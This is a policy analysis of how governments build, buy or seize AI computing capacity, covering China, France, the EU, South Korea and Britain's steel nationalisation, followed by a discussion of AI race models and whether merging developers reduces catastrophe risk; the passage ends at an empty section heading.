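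Cheap electricity was never a strong reason to build so far away. If a chip and its share of the equipment cost $85,000, about what South Korea paid, and last five years, they cost $17,000 a year. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) gives a price of 0.35 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, where the electricity would cost about $1,200 a year. Even if power cost twice as much near Shanghai, an eastern centre busy 60% of the time would cost the same per hour of work as a western one busy 56% of the time. A western centre would therefore lose its cost advantage if it lost more than a few customers because of its location.

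The NDRC justified the programme by saying that electricity could account for 70% of a data centre's operating costs. Operating costs exclude the chips and the building, and Irene and Nick cite an estimate that electricity makes up only about 5% of the total three-year cost of a large AI centre. They also point out that four of the eight official hubs aren't remote. Three cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and the fourth covers Chengdu and Chongqing, the two largest cities in western China.

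Inner Mongolia has done better than most of western China, partly because it is close to Beijing. China Daily reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies have a presence there and have together invested more than 200 billion yuan.

The estimate of 20–30% is also out of date, because demand for AI has grown so quickly. The monthly rent for a server with Nvidia's H100 chips in the Beijing region rose from 65,000 yuan in June 2026 to 96,000 yuan in November, according to a brief report by the financial site 中财网 (2026). An increase of almost half suggests that few of these servers were idle. Although China has too few of the chips that developers want, it has too many of other kinds. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, found that some weaker chips remained under-used because of incompatible software and poor scheduling.

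Private companies misjudged demand too. Everlyn and colleagues explain that China's data-centre industry grew by serving many small customers, which left it with a lot of vacant space and too few buildings suited to AI. Vacant space is a much smaller loss than a building full of idle chips. Everlyn and colleagues also found that published estimates of the country's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, so any national vacancy rate is doubtful.

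### China's national computing network

Beijing responded by tightening the rules on building data centres and making it easier to share them. In 2025 the NDRC began checking new projects more strictly and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the rules told Reuters that developers had to show they had an agreement with a buyer and expected to reach a minimum level of use. President Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars, according to ASPI's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*.

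The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) continues this approach. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that a national network is meant to send work to under-used centres, while the central government takes more control over where to build. She thinks US export controls are behind this. The state can do little to speed up the development of better chips, but it can make better use of the ones it has. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the plan also treats computing as a source of electricity demand that could absorb surplus wind and solar power in the west. This suits jobs that can wait until that power is available.

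So far, China's government can monitor more of the country's computing than it can direct. By July 2026, its monitoring and scheduling platform had connected to about 70% of China's AI computing, according to Xinhua (2026). But Li Chao said in June that the technology and rules for monitoring and scheduling still needed breakthroughs, and that market forces would play the decisive role. A national online marketplace, where businesses largely shop for computing rather than having the state allocate it, has attracted more than 10,000 business users and 200 suppliers.

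Cao Zhiguang, an executive at the computer maker Sugon, told Xinhua that scheduling had raised use across the supercomputing internet from less than 50% to full capacity. Sugon helps run the network and has an interest in praising it, and Cao didn't specify which of the three rates had risen. Many centres would also have filled up without scheduling, because China's AI models processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, over a thousand times as many as two years earlier. A fair test would compare connected centres with similar ones outside the network.

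### The 2-trillion-yuan plan

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. The government would borrow most of the money. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the plan was still in early discussions.

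Shen Zhulin of the National Data Administration had already given the same total in January 2025, predicting that data infrastructure would attract about 400 billion yuan a year, or 2 trillion over five years (Fan, 2025, *National data infra design underway*). Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) therefore dismisses Bloomberg's scoop. But the two figures may cover different spending, because Shen was predicting investment in data infrastructure in general, whereas Bloomberg's sources described a mainly state-funded plan that left out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

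Official estimates have since grown. On 31 July an NDRC spokesman cited a forecast of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in the computing network between 2026 and 2030 (刘, 2026, in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*). The NDRC was then still drafting plans for this network and five others, including water and power. In September the industry ministry published its own plan, with 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure by the end of 2030 (China Daily, 2026, in *Nation's smart computing scale surges*). On 26 November the government released the plan for the communications network (Ma, 2026, in *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks*). These totals cover different things and partly overlap, so they can't be added together. The evidence for the 80% target and the role of the telecom carriers still comes from Bloomberg's sources.

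Even 2 trillion yuan, or about $59 billion a year, is far less than the $760 billion Trivium China expects American hyperscalers to invest in 2026. Construction is cheaper in China, but the 80% target would make good chips harder to get. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, so the supply of suitable domestic chips may limit China before funding does.

China's industry ministry wants the country's AI computing power to reach 9,800 exaflops by 2030, up from 2,185 in June 2026. (One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.) That would require growth of about 40% a year, compared with 177% in the year to June. Either the target is very cautious or officials expect growth to slow sharply.

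### France buys a builder of supercomputers

France, by contrast, bought a company that designs and builds supercomputers. It became the sole shareholder of Bull on 31 March 2026, eight months after signing the agreement with the seller, Atos. The price was up to €404 million, of which €104 million depends on future results (Atos, 2026).

Bull makes computers rather than running a data centre, so it has no utilisation rate. It has about 3,000 employees, and its sales rose 16% to €720 million in 2025. The French state now controls Bull's skills, its designs and a factory in Angers, and no foreign company can buy them without the state's consent. This matters most for defence, because Bull makes computers used to develop nuclear weapons.

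Owning Bull doesn't give France control of the chips in Bull's supercomputers, which come from American companies. Bull completed Jupiter, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, with Nvidia's chips, and will use AMD's in Alice Recoque, a more powerful machine due in 2027. AFP's *French state buys nuclear supercomputer firm* (2026) reports that Bull wants European companies to supply 80% of the components in its future machines. The remaining 20% could easily include the chips, which are the most important component.

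Owning Bull doesn't automatically give France any computing either. Jupiter is in Germany, and the French government would still have to buy a machine for its own AI developers. At South Korea's price of about $85,000 a chip, the money for Bull would have bought roughly 5,500 chips. Those would be outdated in a few years, while a well-run company can keep designing new machines. Bull's sales also bring in money, though the state could lose it if Bull becomes as dependent on government orders as it was in the 1970s.

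### The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

The EU's AI factories are supercomputing centres that also help researchers and companies develop AI. There are 19 of them, and European investment in supercomputing and AI factories should reach €10 billion between 2021 and 2027, according to *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (Kapoor, 2026). These figures don't measure how much of the machines' capacity is used.

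Developers have trained AI models on Europe's public supercomputers. A group of universities and companies used MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona to train EuroLLM, which covers all the EU's official languages. Silo AI also trained models on public supercomputers. But these models were far too small to compete at the frontier. The EU's nineteen AI factories can serve many researchers across many countries, which is a good reason to have them, but the distance between them makes a single large training run across them impractical.

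The gigafactories are supposed to fix this. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven of them, backed by as much as €10 billion of EU and national money. It hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. At South Korea's price, the combined €30 billion would buy about 400,000 chips. The EU originally wanted more than 100,000 chips at each site, so that would be enough for only about four of the seven. A bigger order might lower the price, and private investors might contribute more, but newer chips tend to cost more.

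The programme has been slow. The European Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025 and opened the call for bids 17 months later. World AI compute grows about fivefold in that time. Construction could take longer still. Kapoor notes that new data centres in parts of Europe can wait years to connect to the electricity grid. Partly for this reason, Kapoor wants developers to help pay for the grid, and wants researchers and smaller firms to have access to computing that the public helped fund.

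If private investors provide two-thirds of the money, they will want paying customers. That should help keep the gigafactories busy, but the chips may end up running commercial services for large companies while the researchers and start-ups the subsidy was meant to help have to wait.

### South Korea's shared chips

South Korea moved faster. Its parliament approved extra money for AI chips in May 2025, the government chose three cloud companies by July, and some services were due to start before the end of the year. The programme cost 1.46 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) for roughly 13,000 chips, according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026).

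| Operator | Chips | Owned or run by the government | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 | 6,120 | B200 |
| Naver Cloud | 3,056 | 2,296 | H200 |
| Kakao | 2,424 | 2,040 | B200 |
| Total | 13,136 | 10,456 | |

The companies keep about a fifth of the chips for their own use. This may be a cheap way for the state to pay for buildings and staff, because it gets an experienced operator and doesn't have to build a data centre. But it raises the average cost of each chip left for the government from about $84,000 to about $105,000.

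The programme also shows how much allocation matters. NHN's government chips form two clusters, one with 4,080 chips and the other with 2,040. The larger cluster could perform about five times as many operations per second as the 768 chips that each team in the national contest received. The government owned a machine big enough for a much larger run but chose to divide its capacity among many users, and it had some reason to, since it had 215 projects to support.

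In September 2026 only about half of the chips were in use, although the South Korean government had allocated more than 10,000 and had promised to reassign idle ones. Over a five-year life, the programme costs 292 billion won a year, so a year at half capacity would waste about 146 billion won. By comparison, the whole contest had cost about 200 billion won by September 2026.

Such waste is easy to explain if users get chips for a fixed period. A research group may need its full share for two weeks of training and then spend a month studying the results. It won't give up the chips during that month if it fears it won't get them back. The government could take back chips that stay idle for a week and guarantee their former users a place near the front of the queue.

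### Cost, delay and results

| Programme | Cost | Speed | Reported use | Models or machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's local centres | 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in 2024 | Often under a year to build | 20–30% in mid-2025 | No reliable list |
| China's national network | Forecasts of 2–4 trillion yuan over five years | Full connection due by 2028 | "Full" on one part, according to Sugon | PanGu and PengCheng Mind on the earlier C2NET |
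| France's purchase of Bull | Up to €404 million | Eight months from agreement to completion | Does not apply | Jupiter, before the purchase |
| EU AI factories | About €10 billion for 2021–2027, with supercomputers | Varies by site | Not part of the spending totals | Small open models such as EuroLLM |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | 17 months from announcement to call for bids | Not yet built | None yet |
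| South Korea's shared chips | 1.46 trillion won | About seven months from budget to first services | About half in September 2026 | Models from the national contest |

The rates of use aren't comparable. The estimate for China's local centres comes from four unnamed people in 2025, and South Korea's figure applies to newer chips at a time of much higher demand. None of the figures tracks the same machines over several years, so they can't show whether a government or a private owner would have kept the machines busier.

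Even so, China and South Korea, the two best-documented cases, both got their data centres running quickly and then had trouble finding enough suitable work for them. A ministry can buy chips with a single decision made in a few months, but keeping them busy takes thousands of small decisions by people who know what each user needs. The NDRC's rule that a project must have a buyer before construction starts is a sensible response, though a state-owned buyer may sign without needing the computing.

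South Korea will probably find it easier to keep the 10,000 chips for its frontier project busy if one developer gets them all, because a large training run can occupy a whole cluster day and night for months. The chips would then be used much more fully than they were across 215 separate projects, but that would not show whether the resulting model was any good.

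## What would taking over private data centres cost?

A government that can't wait for new public data centres may consider taking over private ones. There is no well-documented case of a state seizing an AI data centre, so the best recent evidence comes from other industries. In 2025 Britain took control of a steelworks and the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia, both of which were Chinese-owned.

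### How Britain took over a steelworks

In 2020 the Chinese company Jingye bought British Steel, which has Britain's last two working blast furnaces. The following account comes from *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. In March 2025 Jingye said it was losing £700,000 a day. It turned down £500 million of government money for cleaner furnaces and announced plans to close the existing ones. Officials advised ministers that they had no affordable way to save steelmaking at Scunthorpe. The business department had no budget for a takeover and no legal power to carry one out.

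Ministers changed course when they learned of cancelled and diverted orders for raw materials. Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed an emergency law that day. The law let the business secretary instruct British Steel but left the shares with Jingye. Officials and consultants arrived the same day, barred Jingye's representatives from the site and blocked their access to the company's accounts. Two days later the company had an interim chief executive. On 25 April it was still only one day from its minimum stock of iron ore pellets.

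By the end of January 2026 the government had spent £377 million, almost all of it on raw materials, wages, energy and other running costs. Production had missed its target almost every week. By June the working capital alone had reached about £555 million, according to the trade publication Argus Media. The National Audit Office warned that the total could exceed £1.5 billion in 2028, not counting any compensation.

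The UK government took ownership of British Steel 15 months after taking control of it. The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026) became law on 15 July and allowed ministers to transfer the company's shares or property. Ministers nationalised the company the next day (Kirka, 2026, *‘British Steel now belongs to the British people’*). The government did not plan to appoint a valuer until the autumn.

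A data centre would be easier to take over than a steelworks in one respect, because computers can be switched off for a week without much harm, whereas a blast furnace that cools down is costly to restart. But an operator that expected a takeover could move its newest servers abroad while parliament was debating it. A data centre full of recent chips is also likely to be profitable, so its owner would have a much stronger claim to compensation than Jingye has.

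### What the law allows

France, Germany and Britain are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects companies' property as well as people's. A state may take property in the public interest if it follows the law and strikes a fair balance with the owner's rights. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), the state must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. It can pay less than the market price when it is pursuing aims such as economic reform, but only exceptional circumstances justify paying nothing.

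The European Court of Human Rights gives governments a lot of freedom over how much compensation to pay. In *Lithgow And Others v The United Kingdom* (1986), owners of shipbuilding and aircraft companies complained that Britain had paid too little when it nationalised them in 1977. Britain had based compensation on the companies' value about three years earlier, without adjusting for inflation. The court upheld this because it overrules a parliament's decision on compensation only if that decision is "manifestly without a reasonable foundation". It also held that the stricter international standard of compensation protects only foreign owners. A government could therefore pay a domestic data-centre company less than an American one, even though the policy is meant to strengthen domestic industry.

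National constitutions may be stricter. In January 1982 France's Constitutional Council rejected the compensation formula in President Mitterrand's nationalisation law, and the government had to offer shareholders more. South Korea's constitution forbids the state from nationalising private companies or controlling their management, except under a law that meets an urgent defence or economic need.

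Emergency powers are faster but rarely lead to ownership. Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers make regulations to requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation". The regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, and a UK government review (2022) describes them as temporary laws for the most serious emergencies. The state could use them to control a data centre during a cyberattack, but they are a poor basis for a national laboratory. Confiscation could in principle be permanent, though the owner would keep its rights under the Convention.

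Britain can also block or undo company acquisitions under the National Security and Investment Act, which a minister cited in January 2026 in answer to a question about data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres*, 2026). In 2022 the government used the Act to make Nexperia sell most of a Welsh chip factory, which went to another private company. The Act lets the state remove an unwanted buyer, but not acquire the site for itself.

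In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", usually the market price, when the government takes private property for public use. The president also needs legal authority to seize property. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without the approval of Congress. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and allocate scarce supplies. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. According to the Cairo Review, a direct takeover of an American laboratory would raise constitutional and compensation questions that would take a long time to resolve.

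| Power | What the government gets | Permanent ownership? | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expropriation in Europe | The site or the whole company | Yes | An amount reasonably related to value |
| Civil Contingencies Act, Britain | Use of property in a grave emergency | Not in practice | Possibly nothing, subject to the Convention |
| Goods Availability Act, Netherlands | Power to block or reverse company decisions | No | Nothing for the shares, which the owner keeps |
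| Taking under the Fifth Amendment, US | The property | Yes, with legal authority | Usually the market price |
| Defense Production Act, US | First place in the queue, or a share of capacity | No | The price of what it orders |

Investment treaties can make expropriation more expensive when the owner is foreign. A typical treaty allows expropriation only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with prompt payment of the full market value. Alvarez and Potocnik (2019) note that specialists in EU law, human rights and investment law have each claimed that their own field gives owners the most protection. A foreign owner may be able to choose among these three bodies of law.

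American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so their treaty rights matter most here. South Korea's trade agreement with the United States lets an American investor take the South Korean government to international arbitration. The United States has no such agreement with Britain, France, Germany or Japan. An American owner there would have to rely on the local courts, pressure from Washington and, in the three European countries, the European Court of Human Rights.

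### Agreeing on a price

The dispute over British Steel shows how far apart an owner and a government can be on compensation. Jingye, which paid about £53 million for the company, asked for consultations under the investment treaty between Britain and China, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026). In Westminster Brief's *British Steel*, a record of a parliamentary debate, a minister says that an independent valuer will decide the compensation and that it "could be nil". The valuer must also take environmental and safety liabilities into account, according to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*. Jingye says it put substantial money into the company over five years and calls the offer "virtually zero", according to Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British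 Steel nationalization* (2026).

A modern AI data centre clearly has value, but the amount would be open to dispute. Suppose a site cost €10 billion. The chips and servers cost €7 billion and lose their value evenly over five years. The building, power supply and cooling cost €3 billion and lose theirs evenly over 20 years. On this basis, the site is worth €6.9 billion after two years.

The owner would probably prefer a valuation based on future income. Suppose the site would earn €2.5 billion a year after running costs for three more years, and the owner could then sell the building for €2.25 billion. With future amounts discounted at 10% a year, the site is worth €7.9 billion. If rents are a quarter higher, it is worth €9.5 billion. The European court's guide supports counting the value of the business as well as the physical assets, and cites a case about a quarry. The valuation date also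 affects the amount, because rents for AI chips can change a lot within months, as they did around Beijing in 2026.

The formula Britain used in 1977 could even favour the owner of a data centre. It hurt shipbuilders because it relied on a three-year-old valuation, which left out the inflation and growth since then. For a site full of AI chips, the same formula would usually base the price on a time when the chips were newer and worth more.

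The government may also have to pay several owners. One company often owns the building while its tenants own the servers, and lenders may have a claim on the chips. If the state takes only the building, it could have no right to use the computers in it. The European court sometimes treats a lease as property, and it protects intellectual property, which could include the models stored on the servers.

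A slow legal dispute is expensive for whoever holds the site. In the example, the site loses €1.55 billion of its value in the third year, or more than €4 million a day. If a dispute keeps the chips idle for six months, the country loses €700 million of the computing equipment's value to ageing alone.

### What investors would charge for the risk

A takeover of one site also affects sites that the government never touches, because their owners may fear that they are next. Suppose investors want a return r where there is no such risk. If the chance of a takeover each year is h, and the government would pay a share c of the value, investors expect to lose h(1 − c) of their money in an average year. They therefore need to earn that much more in the years without a takeover:

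required return ≈ r + h(1 − c)

With r = 10%, h = 5% and c = 0.5, the required return rises to 12.5%. On a €10 billion site, the extra 2.5 points come to €250 million a year. (The formula is an approximation. If the year's earnings are at risk as well as the investment, the exact figure is 12.8%, or about €280 million.)

The table shows how the extra yearly cost of a €10 billion site depends on the two things investors worry about.

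| Yearly chance of a takeover | No compensation | Half the value | 90% of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €100 million | €50 million | €10 million |
| 5% | €500 million | €250 million | €50 million |

These costs fall as the site ages, because the owner has less to lose. After two years, the €250 million would fall to about €170 million.

Underpaying one owner can therefore cost more than it saves. Suppose a government takes a site worth €10 billion and pays half, saving €5 billion. If private investors have another €50 billion in the country's data centres and now see a 5% yearly risk of the same treatment, they need an extra €1.25 billion a year in returns, which adds up to the full saving in four years. The data centres' customers, including domestic AI developers, pay much of this through higher prices. Investors will drop projects that can't earn the extra return and put the chips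 in another country.

Full compensation would remove the extra cost whatever the chance of a takeover, since 1 − c would be zero. A government that wants to keep the option of a takeover should therefore promise full market value by law, well before it needs to act. If it then took over a site like the one in the example, it would have to pay the whole €7–10 billion.

A 5% yearly risk of takeover is high for a rich democracy, because it implies a 23% chance within five years. Nobody has measured the real figure for data centres. *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (Arnoldi, 2026) reports Jingye's claim that its treatment may put off international investors, but Jingye is seeking compensation, which gives it a strong incentive to say so. British Steel was also losing money and about to close its furnaces, so the owner of a busy data centre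 might reasonably think its own risk was much lower.

### What a seized site loses

A state that takes over a data centre gets the machines but may not get what it needs to keep them useful. If Malaysia seized an American site, for example, the site would presumably lose any exemption it had from the November rule on chip exports. Malaysia would then need a licence from the US government after expropriating an American company. The US could also extend the rule to other countries that seized American property.

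Chips already installed also fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s in 2024, faults in the chips and their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, if half the faults required a new chip, a site would need to replace about 4.5% of its chips each year. If it couldn't get replacements, it would lose about 13% of its capacity in three years. It could keep running by using parts from some servers to repair others, so its capacity would shrink gradually.

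Software problems could stop a nationalised data centre much sooner. Nvidia's basic software would keep running, although the state might lose updates, security fixes and technical support. Amazon, Google and Microsoft manage their data centres with their own software, much of it controlled from elsewhere. A company that lost a site could disconnect it from the rest of its network. The state's engineers would then have to wipe the servers and install their own system, which could take months. Google's and Amazon's own chips would be harder to reuse than Nvidia's because fewer outsiders know how to run them.

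The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* addresses a version of this problem with "continuity obligations", for which ministers set the payment and terms by regulation. In British law on failing banks, the same term means a duty on a bank's former sister companies to keep supplying it with services. That duty works if British courts can enforce it against those companies. A British minister would find it much harder to make engineers in Seattle maintain a data centre that their employer no longer owned.

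British Steel kept a workforce of about 4,000 people who knew how to run the furnaces. A data centre has far fewer staff on site, and some of its most important staff work remotely for the former owner. The state could offer local technicians their old jobs, but it would have to compete with private companies to replace the specialists in networks and large clusters.

Customers might leave too. A bank with a contract to rent computing from Microsoft may not want a government department to run the machines that hold its data. If customers leave, the state loses income that would have helped pay for the site. That may not matter if the state wants every chip for a national laboratory, but those customers will still need computing, and they will bid up the price of what remains in private hands.

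### Retaliation and the Nexperia case

The Dutch government used a milder measure than expropriation on Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes simple chips in huge numbers and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the economic affairs minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, because he feared that Nexperia would move knowledge and production to China. The government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that he could block or reverse the company's decisions while normal production continued. The order could last at most a year, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*.

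The minister had authority over the head office but not the factories in China that assembled and tested Nexperia's chips. China banned exports from those factories, and another law firm, CMS, describes the result as a production crisis across the global car industry. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that European production lines stalled for several weeks. China began to ease the ban in early November, and the minister suspended his order later that month.

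A separate court case continued, in which Amsterdam judges had already suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's shares under administrators. Zhang has demanded €8 billion in damages from the Dutch government, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). In September 2026 a Chinese court froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) belonging to Nexperia and to ITEC, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, its Chinese subsidiary and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

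The company's future was still unsettled more than 13 months after the order. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that court-appointed officials were looking for buyers for a majority or minority stake. Under the assumptions in the example above, a data centre that was new when the dispute began would have lost more than a sixth of its value by then.

Not all of this resulted from the minister's order. The court case arose from concerns that Nexperia's other directors already had about how Zhang ran the company, and no court has awarded the damages claimed. But the export ban followed the order directly, even though the Dutch government had not taken ownership of Nexperia.

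A country that seized an American data centre would be in a weaker position than the Netherlands was. China could hold back one stage in the production of cheap chips, and carmakers could eventually find other suppliers. The United States could hold back the best AI chips and access to the best models, as it briefly did with two models in June 2026. The US government might decide that one site was not worth a dispute with an ally, but a country that depends on American technology would still be risking its whole supply.

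### Buying, reserving or building instead

A government can avoid most of these costs by buying from a willing seller at an agreed price, as France did with Bull. The seller can promise to transfer staff, licences and support contracts, and other investors have no reason to fear that their own assets will be seized. The government can also build its own data centre, which adds to the country's supply of chips instead of moving existing ones between users.

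Reserving capacity is the closest substitute for a requisition. Excluding electricity and staff, the €10 billion site costs its owner about €2.55 billion in the first year: €1 billion for a 10% return and €1.55 billion in lost value. A government that reserved a tenth of the site would therefore pay about €255 million. That is roughly what investors would charge for the takeover risk in the main example, but here the government would get computing capacity in return. The operator could lower the bill by renting the reserved chips to customers who accept interruptions.

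Governments could make such a reserve a condition of planning permission or a grid connection for new sites. The European court has sometimes accepted restrictions without compensation when the owner knew about them before investing. Developers would still factor in the cost, but they could estimate it in advance, unlike the cost of a vague threat of nationalisation.

These methods work only if the government acts early enough or the owner cooperates. In a sudden emergency there is no time to build, and a contract helps only if the government has already signed it. An owner may also refuse every reasonable offer. Britain turned to compulsion only after more than two years of talks, when closure was weeks away. A similar case for AI would be a bankrupt developer about to ship the country's only large cluster to a foreign buyer.

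A contract also can't protect a country from the operator's own government. If the US government ordered an American company to stop serving foreign customers, the company would probably obey, whatever it had promised France or South Korea. The host country could then requisition the data centre and run open-weight models on the chips until they wore out. By then it would have less to lose from American retaliation, but it would need engineers who had already practised running the data centre without the company's help.

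## Would consolidation make AI development safer?

A government that buys or merges its AI developers becomes partly responsible for any harm their models do. Consolidation could make such harm more or less likely by changing how hard developers race, how well they guard their models, how carefully they test them and who gives them orders. Most writing on this is about the United States, where a single project would have the world's best model. A Korean or French champion would start well behind, so some of the arguments don't apply to it.

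### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

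A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

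s = µ/(e × n)

If the formula gives a value above 1, teams choose complete safety. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from being reckless.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for three levels of information.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
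|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Merging three teams into two lowers the risk in every column. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, but they found one exception, where extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win a race of five than a race of two.

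Information about rivals' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader takes care only in proportion to its lead over the second team. Published test scores could therefore add to the pressure to cut safety. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms that can change speed at any time, suggests that rivals may also hold back. The firms race if the danger is low and slow down together if it is high, and in between either outcome is possible. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes similar work in which hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep holding back. Secrecy may therefore make a single sprint safer but a long contest more dangerous, and AI development looks more like a long contest.

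### Merging at home with rivals abroad

A merger removes only domestic teams from the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task. If one country had merged four of them into one, 69 would have been left. Few of the 72 were near the frontier, but most of the developers that governments now want to merge aren't near it either.

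In the race model, the effect of merging a laggard's teams depends on how capable the merged team becomes. Suppose everyone knows that the leading foreign team has a capability of 2.0, the second foreign team has 1.6, and two domestic teams have 1.2 and 1.1. With e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the domestic teams merge and reach 1.5, the chance of disaster stays the same because the merged team is still third. If they reach 1.8, the leader's lead shrinks to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

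In this model, a national champion that catches up makes the world more dangerous, at least until it is well ahead. The danger is smaller if the two leaders are on good terms. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4, the same as before the merger. A Korean developer that caught up with OpenAI would probably alarm the US government less than a Chinese one would.

Gan's newer model quantifies the effect of the number of laboratories. It covers a period in which AI does a growing share of the research needed to improve AI. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on this research. Finishing early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all.

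| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories | 27.7 months | 53% |
| A common limit on research, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| A common limit on research, with any delay | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% assumption from someone else's scenario, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages. Going from three laboratories to two helps a little less than a rule that slows all three by up to a year, and far less than a rule with no cap on the delay. A government that worries about racing could therefore regulate its developers instead of merging them.

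Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals and includes only laboratories at the frontier. A country with no frontier laboratory can't reduce the number of frontier laboratories by merging its own. It can't slow them by example either. When one laboratory in the model restrains itself, its rivals only partly follow, and they would presumably respond even less to a developer six months behind.

Competition can also make developers more careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that racing may lead developers to test less and release sooner, but notes that legal liability and the advantages of a reliable product can have the opposite effect. Both race models assume that speed and safety always conflict. A bank choosing between two Korean AI models might well prefer the safer one.

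### Alarming other states

A state project may also provoke foreign governments. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the case for an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The project's supporters assume that the first country to build superintelligence could defeat any other, including a nuclear power. But if China and Russia believe this too, they have a reason to attack the project before it is finished. They might instead steal the results. Weak security would let them keep up this way, but strong security would make an attack more tempting.

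The United States could escape this dilemma if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to hide its progress, but that is hard when a project needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or its rivals might see no need to attack because they expect to win, but then the race would be very close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

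Katzke and Futerman think rival states would both be better off holding back, and illustrate this with a game. Two states get 10 each if neither races and 1 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That threshold depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back.

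Little of this applies to South Korea, Japan or France. No foreign government is likely to think 10,000 chips in South Korea could overturn the nuclear balance. Other middle-sized countries would probably respond by subsidising their own champions, which would waste money but wouldn't lead to war.

The argument fits China much better because China has nuclear weapons, about a tenth of the world's AI compute and models that trail the frontier by months. If the Chinese government merged DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the US government might interpret the merger as the start of a Manhattan Project and respond by tightening its export controls or merging American laboratories. The AI 2027 scenario describes much the same sequence.

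### One site to guard and to attack

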